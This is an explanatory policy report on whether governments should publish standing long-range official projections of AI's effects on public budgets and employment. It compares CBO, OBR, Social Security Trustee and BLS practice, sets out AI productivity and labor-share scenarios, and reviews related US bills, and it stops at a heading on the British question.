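# Should governments publish standing long-range projections of AI's effects on budgets and jobs?

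## What official long-range projections are and who makes them

Public bodies in many countries calculate how government debt, pension costs or employment would change over the next ten to seventy-five years under stated assumptions, and publish the results as long-range projections. Legislators use them to judge whether current taxes can cover the spending already promised, and students and job counselors use them to see which occupations are likely to grow. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change most of the inputs to these projections, including economic growth, the number of people working and the share of national income paid to them as wages. The question is whether governments should also publish regular official projections of AI's effects.

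To count as a standing AI projection, a series would need five features. An official body would produce it, on a fixed calendar, so that it came out even in years when nobody in government wanted it. It would look at least ten years ahead. Its methods would be public, so that outsiders could rerun the numbers. It would also cover budgets and jobs together, because a worker who loses a job stops paying tax on the wages and may claim benefits. A one-off commissioned study of AI and employment would not qualify, and neither would a budget outlook that mentions AI only in a sentence about productivity.

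### Projections, forecasts and scores

A forecast describes what forecasters expect to happen. A projection works out what follows from a set of assumptions, and for public finances the usual assumption is that policy stays as it is. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) shows how far the two can differ. It is published by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal institution, meaning a publicly funded, nonpartisan body that forecasts or assesses the public finances. In nearly all of the report's fifty-year scenarios, government debt ends up on an ever-rising path, but the OBR thinks it almost certain that some future government would act before debt reached the projected levels. The projected debt is therefore a measure of the size of the problem, not a prediction. In the central case, the budget balance before interest would have to improve by 3.8 percent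 of GDP from 2031–32 onwards for debt to be no higher than 95 percent of GDP at the end of the fifty years.

In practice, projections and forecasts overlap. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget estimates, has written that its projections are not intended to predict outcomes. In 2018 testimony to Congress, it also described them as its best estimates of how the budget would evolve if existing laws did not change. The two statements are compatible because CBO assumes that laws will stay the same but forecasts how the economy will develop under them. AI is part of the economy, so a budget office that included AI's effects in its central projection would be forecasting them, even if it called the result a projection.

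Suppose a budget office projects that, under current law, workers will earn $10 trillion a year for the next ten years and the government will run deficits totaling $20 trillion. That is the baseline, the official central projection against which legislators measure changes in policy. A bill proposes an extra 1 percent tax on wages. It would raise $100 billion a year, or $1 trillion over the budget window, the period a cost estimate covers (usually ten years in the United States). The bill's score, the official estimate of how much it changes the budget relative to the baseline, is therefore a deficit reduction of $1 trillion. If the office also accounts for people working less because of the tax, and estimates the lost revenue at $50 billion, it is using dynamic scoring, and the score drops to $950 billion.

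If the office repeats the calculation on the assumption that AI holds wages down to $9 trillion a year, the same bill raises $900 billion before any dynamic effects. This is a scenario, a projection under one chosen set of assumptions, which the office publishes without claiming that it is the most likely. The official score remains $1 trillion unless the office moves the lower wages into its baseline, which would also change the score of every other bill that affects wages or depends on them. Much of the later disagreement about what governments should publish concerns this difference between a scenario and the baseline.

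A scorekeeper is a body whose baseline and scores serve as the reference in political debate, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the standard example. Its baseline is the benchmark for deciding whether a bill triggers Congress's budget enforcement procedures, according to *CBO Explains How It Develops the Budget Baseline*. For tax bills, CBO must use estimates from a separate body, the Joint Committee on Taxation, so an AI baseline would need the cooperation of both.

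### Total factor productivity and the labor share

Two economic quantities would carry much of AI's effect into any of these projections. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. Economists cannot observe it directly and compute its growth as what remains of output growth after they subtract the contributions of more labor and more capital:

output growth = (labor share × growth of labor) + (capital share × growth of capital) + TFP growth

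If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital receives 40 percent, then growth of 0.5 percent in hours worked and 2 percent in capital contributes 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 percentage points to economic growth. If the economy grew by 2.1 percent, the remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) describes a CBO model of this kind, which estimates the economy's maximum sustainable output mainly from the labor force, the services of the capital stock and TFP.

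The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It matters to a treasury because governments often tax wages more heavily than profits. Social Security, the US pension system, is an extreme case because payroll taxes supplied 91.3 percent of its trust funds' income in 2025. AI could raise TFP while lowering the labor share, so the economy could grow without a proportionate rise in revenue.

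### Five existing series

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has the most detailed mandate. The *Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974* requires its director to report to the two budget committees by February 15 each year. Statute also sets most of the rules for building its baseline, including the assumption that current tax and spending laws generally remain in place. In February 2026, CBO projected that federal debt held by the public would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036 (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). CBO then extends the ten-year figures to thirty years, with debt reaching 175 percent of GDP in 2056, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. CBO conveys uncertainty largely through alternative scenarios, and its *Long-Term Economic Analysis* page lists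 a companion report with eight of them.

The section of the 1974 Act on CBO's duties does not mention a thirty-year projection, but it allows the director to submit any further reports the committees need for their work. A standing AI projection could probably start under the same clause, without new legislation, although it would be easier to drop than one required by statute.

The Social Security Trustees have the longest record. The Social Security Act requires their board to report to Congress every year on the finances of the pension and disability funds, and *The 2026 Annual Report of the Board of Trustees* (2026) is the 86th such report. Four of the board's six seats go to holders of government posts, including the Secretary of the Treasury, and the two seats for public representatives are vacant. The report projects the funds' finances under three sets of assumptions. The intermediate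 set contains the board's best estimates, and the low-cost and high-cost sets give a range in which the trustees think actual costs are likely to fall. An appendix adds stochastic projections, which vary the assumptions at random over many runs to produce a spread of results. Under the intermediate set, the combined reserves run out in 2034, after which income would cover 83 percent of scheduled benefits.

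In Britain, the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act of 2011 gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) the duty "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". The OBR projects each year's receipts and spending by multiplying the average tax paid and public spending received at each age by the number of people official statisticians expect at that age. It shows uncertainty through many scenarios. Its baseline assumes that total factor productivity grows by 1 percent a year, with alternatives of 1.3 and 0.2 percent. Growth of 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent lowers projected debt by about 120 percent of GDP over fifty years, provided that governments do not spend the extra revenue. The OBR's governing charter also requires the Treasury to respond to the report, and an AI series could include the same requirement.

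The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the statistical agency of the US Department of Labor, projects employment. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment rising from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Of the five series, this one gives the least information about uncertainty. BLS publishes single values without ranges and advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes more than at exact figures. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so the series can show how jobs are distributed among industries and occupations but cannot show a general shortage of work.

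The council of EU finance ministers mandates the European Union's Ageing Report, and the European Commission and officials from the member states agree on assumptions before anyone projects spending. Each country then runs its own pension model, which the others review, while the Commission projects spending on health care, long-term care and education with common models. The assumptions and methods volume of the European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* (2023) lists the standard sensitivity tests around the baseline. One test assumes that total factor productivity growth settles at 0.6 or 1.0 percent a year instead of 0.8. The European Central Bank considers the projections an important element in applying the EU's reformed fiscal rules.

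| Series | Horizon | Frequency | What it covers of budgets | What it covers of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 10 years, extended to 30 | Ten-year baseline two or three times a year; detailed thirty-year version usually once | The federal budget | National employment and unemployment |
| Social Security Trustees | 75 years | Yearly | Social Security only | Assumptions about the labor force |
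| OBR | 50 years | Every two years, inside a yearly report | The whole public sector | Size of the workforce |
| BLS | 10 years | Yearly | Nothing | Employment by industry and occupation |
| EU Ageing Report | To 2070 | Every three years | Pensions, health care, long-term care, education | Participation and employment rates by country |

All five series have an official author, a regular calendar, a long horizon and published methods. But the series with the most detail on jobs doesn't project budgets, and the budget series mostly treat employment as a total. A standing AI projection would have to combine detailed job projections with budget projections, which is harder than adding a chapter to either kind of series.

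### Why pensions suit projection, and how far AI does

Pension projections work as well as they do because so many of their inputs are already known. Everyone who will turn 67 in the United States before 2093 is alive today, apart from later immigrants. The Trustees chose a seventy-five-year horizon because it covers the remaining lifetime of virtually all current participants. The law fixes the payroll tax rate, at 12.4 percent, and the benefit formulas. As a result, projected income as a share of taxable payroll hardly differs between the low-cost, intermediate and high-cost assumptions.

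Costs are much less certain. Under the intermediate assumptions, the retirement fund's annual cost rises to 18.65 percent of taxable payroll in 2086, while under the low-cost assumptions it generally falls, from 13.54 percent in 2026 to 12.40 percent. In the 2026 report, the Social Security Trustees lowered the number of children they expect per woman in the long run from 1.90 to 1.75, and this one change was the largest reason the seventy-five-year deficit grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of payroll. Pensions are a favorable case for projection because the rules and the people already born are known, but projectors still have to estimate the rest.

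Some of this carries over to AI. Tax rates and benefit formulas are set in law regardless of technology, so a budget office given a projected path for employment, wages, profits and output can estimate revenue and spending with its existing tools. Most of the people who will be working in 2036 are also already alive, and statisticians know what jobs many of them do now.

AI's effects are harder to project than those of an aging population because demographers can count the people who will retire in 2060, but nobody can count the AI systems of 2040 or infer their abilities, price and adoption from data on earlier systems. Official projections usually fill such gaps with historical trends. Betz reports that CBO takes its long-run rate of total factor productivity (TFP) growth from a weighted average of the past twenty-five years and adds the effects of policies or economic changes that depart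 far from that experience. BLS likewise assumes that technology will progress about as it has before, and acknowledges that if technology advanced much faster than in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

Mistakes about AI would also surface sooner than mistakes about birth rates. If fewer children are born in 2030 than the Trustees expect, the shortfall will barely affect payroll tax receipts until about 2050, so the Trustees will have about twenty annual reports in which to correct the assumption. A wrong guess about how quickly firms adopt AI could show up in wages and tax receipts within the ten-year budget window. That is a reason to revise an AI projection every year and to put little weight on its later decades.

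## What official bodies now project about AI

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) already include AI in their central projections, as a small boost to productivity growth. The OBR has also published scenarios in which technology raises unemployment or lowers labor's share of income. Parts of a standing AI projection exist, but they are in separate publications with different time horizons, and most of the analysis of jobs and wages has been published only once.

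### CBO's 0.1 percentage points

CBO published its first report on AI in December 2024 at the request of the House Budget Committee. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024) describes how AI could affect the federal budget through economic growth, employment and wages, and the distribution of income. The House Budget Committee (2024) called the analysis qualitative, and CBO did not say whether AI would raise or lower revenue and spending. The direction is hard to predict because AI can affect the budget in opposing ways. Software that makes an accountant more productive tends to raise taxable income, but if it replaces the accountant, it moves income from wages to more lightly taxed profits and may add a claim for unemployment benefits.

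In January 2026, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028, but gave no separate figure for it. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, CBO's February baseline has AI adding 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036. Over ten years, that compounds to an economy about 1 percent larger than it would be without AI. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that total economic growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, so AI accounts for about one-eighteenth of that growth.

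The effect on the budget is also small. The Congressional Budget Office projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, or 6.7 percent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $46 trillion. One percent of that is about $460 billion. If the government collected 17.8 percent of the extra output, the share of GDP that CBO projects for total revenue that year, the extra revenue would be about $80 billion, or less than 3 percent of the deficit. This estimate is rough because it ignores any effect of AI on spending, interest rates or the mix of wages and profits.

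The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year and has cited AI's productivity gains in calling for lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Federal Reserve chair, had also adopted this argument. Lawder and Cowan wrote for Reuters that CBO's small estimate undercut it.

CBO's figure may be low because it may count only gains from AI tools that businesses could already buy in late 2025. Quartz, a business news site, quotes CBO as expecting efficiency gains from the generative AI applications "currently in production", and CBO's forecast reflects economic developments only up to December 3, 2025. Taken literally, this means the boost comes from wider use of existing tools, and any gains from better ones would be extra. But one sentence is weak evidence of how CBO built the estimate, and the office may have allowed for some improvement.

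CBO seems to have kept the assumption through at least the middle of 2026. In May, its *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) still relied on the February baseline, and in July The Center Square, a news service, gave 0.1 points as CBO's current assumption. In the meantime, CBO published four alternative economic scenarios in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), which add between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion. All four increase the deficit, so none represents an AI productivity boom that raised revenue.

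### What CBO leaves out

The 0.1-point boost covers the years to 2036, and CBO has not published a separate estimate of AI's effect after that. For a thirty-year debt projection, the later years matter more than the first ten. If the boost ended in 2036, output in 2056 would be about 1 percent higher than without AI. If it continued at the same rate, output would be about 3 percent higher. If AI's effect grew as firms reorganized around it, the difference could be much larger. CBO projects that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056, but readers cannot tell how much of that result depends on AI.

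CBO also gives no figure for AI's effect on jobs. In its baseline, unemployment rises to 4.6 percent in 2026 and then falls to 4.2 percent by 2032. Quartz found no sign in the February report of the white-collar job losses that many commentators expect. Unemployment could fall even if many workers were displaced, as long as they found other jobs, but the baseline does not show how many people would have to move or what they would earn afterwards.

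CBO also has not estimated how the gains from AI would divide between workers and owners of capital, although it has made similar estimates for other recent shocks. In its May answers to senators, it estimated that foreign exporters had absorbed about 5 percent of new US tariffs, then noted newer evidence that the share may have reached 10 to 15 percent by the end of 2025. CBO could estimate this split because import prices show whether foreign sellers have cut what they charge. Nobody collects comparable price data for AI that would show how much of a productivity gain goes to the worker who uses it.

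Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, thinks its productivity figure is too low. He told The Center Square that if he were writing a forecast now, he "would put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence". He did not name a number and added, "I don't think anybody can know". Elmendorf had just co-written *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which presents long-term scenarios of AI's effect on federal debt. He considered the size of the uncertainty a more important lesson for policymakers than any single growth rate. His view is one informed judgment and doesn't show that CBO is wrong.

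### The OBR's larger boost

In a November 2025 briefing paper, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade, twice the boost that CBO uses. Its alternative scenarios ranged from less than 0.1 points to 0.8 points, according to the OBR's July 2026 report. After ten years, the economy would be about 2 percent larger under the central estimate and about 8 percent larger under the highest.

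The OBR cut its overall forecast for medium-term productivity growth in the same month that it published this estimate, by 0.3 percentage points to 1.0 percent a year. AI therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth the OBR expects, and without AI the forecast would be closer to the weak growth Britain has had since the 2008 financial crisis.

The OBR has also calculated that if productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year instead of 1.0, government borrowing in 2030–31 would be about £50 billion lower. It said a larger or faster boost from AI could bring about this higher growth. If productivity grew by only 0.5 percent a year, borrowing would be about £40 billion higher. Both amounts are large compared with the £67 billion the OBR now expects the government to borrow that year. The highest AI estimate is 0.6 percentage points above the central one, so AI alone could raise productivity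 growth by more than the half point used in this calculation.

In October 2026, the OBR looked for signs that the boost had begun. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) cites an official survey in which 30 percent of businesses reported using at least one type of AI in September 2026, up from 15 percent two years earlier. It also compares growth in output per worker from late 2024 to mid-2026 with growth before the pandemic. The rate rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent a year in information and communication, and from 1.1 to 3.7 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. AI could plausibly have had an early effect in those sectors, but growth also rose from 1.1 to 3.2 percent in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably changed less, and it slowed in finance. The OBR left its forecast for growth in total factor productivity unchanged, at 0.8 percent in 2030.

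Even a real boost of 0.2 points would be hard to see in the data. In September 2026, Britain's statistical office revised its estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 percent a year, mostly because it had changed how it measures hours worked. That revision is three times as large as the AI boost the OBR expects. Growth in output per worker, which matters more for the OBR's fiscal forecast, barely changed. An annual AI projection could still track adoption and sector trends, but for several years nobody could use national productivity figures to tell a boost of 0.1 points from one of 0.3.

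### Technology and unemployment

The OBR's main work on AI and jobs is a set of unemployment scenarios from March 2026. In its central forecast at the time, unemployment peaked at about 5.3 percent in 2026 and returned to 4.1 percent by 2030. The OBR attributed the rise mainly to a temporary shortage of demand, but it saw some evidence of a lasting, or structural, increase as well. As possible causes it named AI and the higher cost of employing people after a rise in employers' payroll taxes. It then calculated four alternatives to the central forecast:

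| Scenario | Unemployment | Output by 2030–31 | Average change in yearly borrowing | Change in debt by 2030–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster recovery | Falls to 4.1% by 2027–28 | Unchanged | −£16 billion | About −3% of GDP |
| Deeper downturn | Peaks at 6.8% in 2026–27, then falls to 4.1% | Unchanged | +£20 billion | Over +4% of GDP |
| Technological displacement | Long-run rate rises to 5.5% | Unchanged | +£9 billion | +1.3% of GDP |
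| Higher labor costs | Long-run rate rises to 5.5% | Lower | +£15 billion | +3.5% of GDP |

In the technological displacement scenario, new technology replaces some workers and makes those who remain more productive. The OBR assumes that the extra productivity exactly offsets the lost employment, so GDP doesn't change. It also assumes that the remaining workers do not get higher real pay, so the gain goes to profits. Receipts fall by £6 billion a year on average, because the government loses taxes on wages and consumer spending and recovers only part of the loss through corporation tax. Welfare spending rises by £3 billion a year.

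The result depends heavily on the assumption about output. Unemployment settles at 5.5 percent in both the displacement and higher labor costs scenarios, but in the latter no productivity gain replaces the lost output, and the government borrows £15 billion more a year, compared with £9 billion in the displacement scenario. If AI raised output by more than the displaced workers had produced, the budget would do better than in the displacement scenario and could improve overall. The displacement scenario therefore shows the budget cost of one combination of job losses and productivity gains, and the OBR does not say how likely that combination is.

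The number of displaced workers is also modest. The OBR expected about 58.1 million adults in 2030, with 63.3 percent working or looking for work, for a labor force of nearly 37 million. An unemployment rate of 5.5 percent instead of 4.1 percent means about half a million more people without jobs. In its November 2025 paper, the OBR estimated that AI could substitute for around 10 percent of the labor force over ten years, or about 3.7 million people, and complement the work of a further 30 percent. Workers exposed to substitution will not necessarily lose their jobs or stay unemployed if they do. But the displacement scenario covers only about one in seven of them, and the OBR has not published a scenario for a larger share. It also left out people who give up looking for work, although it acknowledged that their number may rise with higher structural unemployment.

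### A falling labor share

In July 2026, the OBR used a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu to consider the longer-term risk that AI could shift income from wages to profits. Where AI replaces workers in a task, the income from that task goes largely to the AI's owners, and labor's share of income tends to fall. Where AI helps workers do a task, wages and returns to capital both rise, so labor's share could move either way. New tasks that need a lot of labor raise it. The OBR concluded that the net effect was unclear and kept the split between wages and profits roughly constant in its baseline, as it had been in Britain for forty years, including while computers and the internet spread.

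To show what a change would cost, the OBR added a scenario in which wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76. Total GDP stays the same as in the baseline. The loss of revenue follows from the difference between two effective tax rates, meaning the taxes actually paid as a share of each type of income. The rate averages 46 percent on wages and salaries and 27 percent on profits, so moving 20 percent of GDP from one to the other changes tax revenue by:

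20 × (0.27 − 0.46) = −3.8 percent of GDP

Tax revenue falls from about 38 percent of GDP to under 35 percent. Although this loss builds up over forty-five years, it is as large as the improvement in the budget balance that the OBR's central case requires.

The OBR describes the scenario as highly stylized. Halving the wage share is near the upper end of what economists have modeled, though Korinek and Lockwood have considered a larger fall. The scenario holds tax rates fixed for decades, although a government losing this much revenue would probably change them. It also assumes the government can tax all the additional profits. If companies booked some of them abroad, the government would lose more revenue. The OBR mentions this risk, along with the cost of retraining workers and the possibility that AI will make public services cheaper, but it doesn't quantify any of them.

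The most important simplification is that AI reduces workers' share of income without making the economy larger. With tax revenue at 34.2 percent of GDP instead of 38, the economy would need to be about 11 percent larger in 2075–76 to produce the same amount of tax. That would require about 0.23 percentage points of extra annual growth for forty-five years, slightly more than the 0.2 points the OBR expects from AI over the next decade. So even a severe fall in the labor share might leave total revenue close to the baseline if AI's productivity boost lasted. Debt could still be higher, because the OBR generally assumes that spending grows with GDP, apart from pressures such as aging.

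The OBR includes a long-term scenario with faster productivity growth, partly because AI could have a larger effect. In that scenario, debt ends up far below the baseline. But the faster growth and the falling labor share appear in different scenarios, so they don't show what would happen to debt if AI caused both.

### What the two offices publish

The OBR's October 2026 outlook has no separate box on AI. For the risks around unemployment, the OBR referred back to its March scenarios instead of calculating new ones.

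Regularly, as part of a wider forecast:

- CBO's ten-year baseline includes a boost to productivity growth from AI, currently 0.1 percentage points a year.
- The OBR's five-year forecast includes a similar boost, which reaches 0.2 percentage points a year by the medium term.

Once only:

- CBO's 2024 report on how AI could affect the economy and the budget, without estimates.
- The OBR's 2025 range for AI's effect on productivity, and its estimate of how many workers AI could replace or assist.
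- The OBR's March 2026 scenario for unemployment caused by technology.
- The OBR's July 2026 scenario for a falling labor share and its effect on tax revenue.

Not at all:

- A central projection from either office of how many jobs AI will remove or create.
- A CBO estimate of AI's effect on the labor share, or a separate CBO figure for AI's effect on output after 2036.
- A scenario from either office that looks ten years or more ahead and combines faster growth from AI with job losses and a lower labor share.

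## The case for a standing official projection

No prominent person or organization appears to have proposed a standing AI projection in full. The closest proposal comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, whose *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) suggests that the Labor Department recruit a voluntary committee of leading economists. The committee would produce regular forecasts of AI's effects on work for agencies, congressional committees and the public, but it would not project budgets. Some of the arguments below come from people defending other policies, and the rest are the best a supporter could offer.

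### Every baseline already assumes something about AI

A budget office cannot project ten years of revenue without assuming something about AI. Leaving AI out amounts to assuming that it will change nothing beyond past trends. CBO has stated its assumption for productivity growth, but readers have to guess what it assumes about displaced workers, their wages and the years after 2036. No one is known to have made this argument about AI projections in particular. It is still the hardest to answer, because the office doesn't need to forecast AI well to publish an assumption it has already made.

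Suppose a government office's baseline puts unemployment at 4.2 percent in 2032. With that same rate, AI might have displaced nobody, or it might have displaced two million people who found new jobs that pay $15,000 a year less. In the second case, workers earn $30 billion a year less, and Social Security's 12.4 percent payroll tax brings in about $3.7 billion less. A reader who sees only the unemployment rate cannot tell which case the office expects. If the office has no view on AI and simply extends past trends, it could publish that too.

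### Readers supply a number when there is none

Critics can object that a bad official number is worse than none, because legislators and investors would trust it too much. Supporters can reply that people already infer numbers when governments publish none.

In July 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of US federal debt in *AI could solve the US fiscal problem* (2025), with one line labeled "CBO AI scenario". The piece drew on the Congressional Budget Office's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, which compares the baseline with six scenarios that vary economic conditions and two that vary budgetary conditions. The CBO report's abstract does not mention AI, so the label seems to be Apollo's own. A month later, The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported that some investors expected AI's productivity gains to put the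 country on a better fiscal path.

Something similar happened with jobs. *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* (Rowe, 2025) attributed its estimate to a "government report". In 2026, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, repeated the figure without naming its author. One hundred million jobs is more than half of current US employment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects total employment will grow by about six million by 2035. But BLS assumes technology will progress about as it has before, so its projection can't show what faster progress in AI would do. Reporters had no official AI estimate to compare with the 100 million figure.

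These cases show that readers supply their own projections when there is no official one, but they do not show that publishing one would stop this. Apollo relabeled an official scenario, and an official range for AI would give commentators a new high and low figure to quote. The reply supports publishing the assumptions that offices already use, but not inventing a precise figure where they have no basis for one.

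### One reference for competing bills

Members of Congress have begun to write bills whose costs depend on how many jobs AI removes. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced a bill that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the current maximum of 26, when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Unemployment peaks at 4.6 percent in CBO's baseline, so a scorekeeper who considered only that path would estimate the cost of the 52-week benefit at close to zero. A realistic score has to account for the risk of much higher unemployment, and no official body publishes an estimate of how much AI adds to that risk.

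Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would tax large technology companies to pay for training and a stronger safety net, according to endorsements in his office's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). A boom in AI would probably raise the tax's revenue, and heavy job losses would raise the demand for aid. A sponsor could make such a bill look fully paid for by taking a high revenue estimate from a study that is optimistic about AI and a low estimate of job losses from a more cautious one.

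Official scores already partly guard against this, because they measure both sides of a bill against the same baseline. A standing projection would add an explicit figure for displacement. Nobody is known to have asked for an AI projection for this purpose.

### Taxes and benefits take years to change

Governments can rarely build a new tax or benefit in the year they discover they need it. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who endorsed Kelly's bill, recalled that in the early days of the internet "policy arrive[d] years after the consequences did". Elmendorf, the former CBO director, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effects on taxes and spending, and called Congress "definitely behind".

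Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that helped Americans who lost jobs to foreign trade, served 107,454 workers in fiscal 2021 with $633.6 million, or about $5,900 each. Its authorization lapsed in 2022. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of the US workforce, which would be 10 to 12 million people. Even if the displacement were spread over ten years, helping all of them would mean about ten times the program's 2021 caseload every year. At the same cost per worker, this would cost $6 billion to $7 billion a year. The federal government could afford that, but it would need time to find the trainers and caseworkers.

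Governments can adopt some policies without waiting for a projection. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Elmendorf would put job training and placement first because both have needed improvement for decades. A projection matters more for measures that would be serious mistakes if AI displaced few people, such as shifting a large part of taxation from wages to capital.

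### A record that outsiders can check

A one-off study goes out of date, and its authors may never return to check it. A yearly series lets anyone compare old projections with what happened. The most developed plan for such a series is in the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 with cosponsors from both parties.

The bill in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025) would have the Labor Department choose at least 15 occupations for closer study of AI's impact and publish employment forecasts for each one every year, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the forecasters would expect the true figure to fall inside it 60 percent of the time. With 15 occupations and three horizons, a report would contain 45 ranges, and about 27 of them should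 contain the true figure. If only 15 did, the ranges were probably too narrow, although a single surprise about AI could also make many forecasts wrong at once.

The department would then have to grade the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The bill leaves the choice of formula open. A common one for a 60 percent range is:

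score = width of the range + 5 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. Suppose an occupation ends up with 108,000 workers. A forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 scores 20,000, the width of its range. A forecast of 98,000 to 102,000 scores 34,000, which is its width of 4,000 plus five times the 6,000 by which it missed, because the forecaster was too confident. The department would score at least one benchmark the same way, such as a continued trend or a language model's forecast, so anyone could see whether the official forecasts did better.

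The bill allows little time for this record to build up. The forecasts would stop five years after enactment, and the grading after ten. If the department took all the time allowed for the first steps, its first report would appear about 14 months after enactment. Of the eight-year forecasts, only those in that first report would come due before the grading ended. A series that looked further ahead would need even longer to build a record, although large mistakes would start to show in its early years.

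### Estimates from companies that sell AI

Much of the public debate relies on estimates from businesses with a stake in the answer. Besides the Goldman Sachs estimate, Nextgov cites a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei may be right, but an AI company can gain from the belief that its products will replace skilled workers. Outsiders also cannot test a warning as they could test a projection with published methods, by rerunning it.

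Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, makes a similar argument for the department's AI Workforce Research Hub, which the White House called for in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. In FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), he complains of "a lot of speculation" about AI and hopes the Hub will become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work".

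An official projection would still depend on companies, because they hold much of the data. "The government does not have the data," Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, says in Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department has signed data-sharing agreements with firms including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft and Nvidia are also among the 41 founding partners in the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub*. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* notes that firms where AI has had more sensitive effects on staff may decline to share data. The government could analyze company data with public methods, but it could not fully correct for data the companies withheld.

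### The nearest proposals in Washington

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mainly aim to improve data on AI's effects and to train workers. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether the training programs could grow fast enough if AI's effects came sooner than those of earlier technologies. It also sees a need to plan for scenarios in which AI drastically transforms the labor market.

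The table compares two of those six bills with the Hub and a later bill for a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| Proposal | What it would publish | How often | Budget projections | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations | Yearly, for a limited period | None | In a Senate committee as of August 2026 |
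| AI Workforce Research Hub | Analyses and scenarios of AI's effects on work | Recurring | None announced | Labor Department initiative, with partners signed up |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Projected effects on jobs and the economy, then recommendations | Two reports within 13 months | Not among its main topics | Sent to committees in both chambers, spring 2026 |
| AI Workforce Impact Study Act | Jobs lost and created because of AI since November 2022 | Once | None | Introduced June 2026 |

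The PREPARE Act comes closest to a standing projection. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists $53.5 million of authorized funding in the bill for 2026 to 2030, including $18 million for the occupational forecasts. States would have to consider the forecasts when they update their lists of in-demand occupations. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, supported the bill at a Senate hearing in July 2026. He said that better forecasting would help communities prepare workers "before disruption becomes displacement", according to Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*. The bill had not left committee by August, according to Allwork.Space, a news site about work.

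To turn these forecasts into a standing AI projection, Congress would have to remove the five-year limit, extend the horizon beyond eight years and ask a budget office to work out the consequences for taxes and benefits. The forecasts would also have to cover the whole workforce, because a budget office could not estimate national payroll tax receipts from 15 selected occupations.

The Hub's mandate includes recurring analyses and scenario planning for a range of AI impacts, but that mandate comes from a White House plan, which a later administration could drop. The PREPARE Act would write the Hub into law for four years.

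Neither bill would create a regular series of projections. The commission bill would produce projections only once. MeriTalk reports that an interim report on AI's projected effects would be due within seven months and legislative recommendations within thirteen. The GAO bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Impact Study Act of 2026* (2026), covers only past effects. It would give GAO a year to estimate how many people had lost or gained jobs because of AI up to the date of enactment, and to assess the limits of federal data. Either report could supply a starting point for a series.

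### The British question

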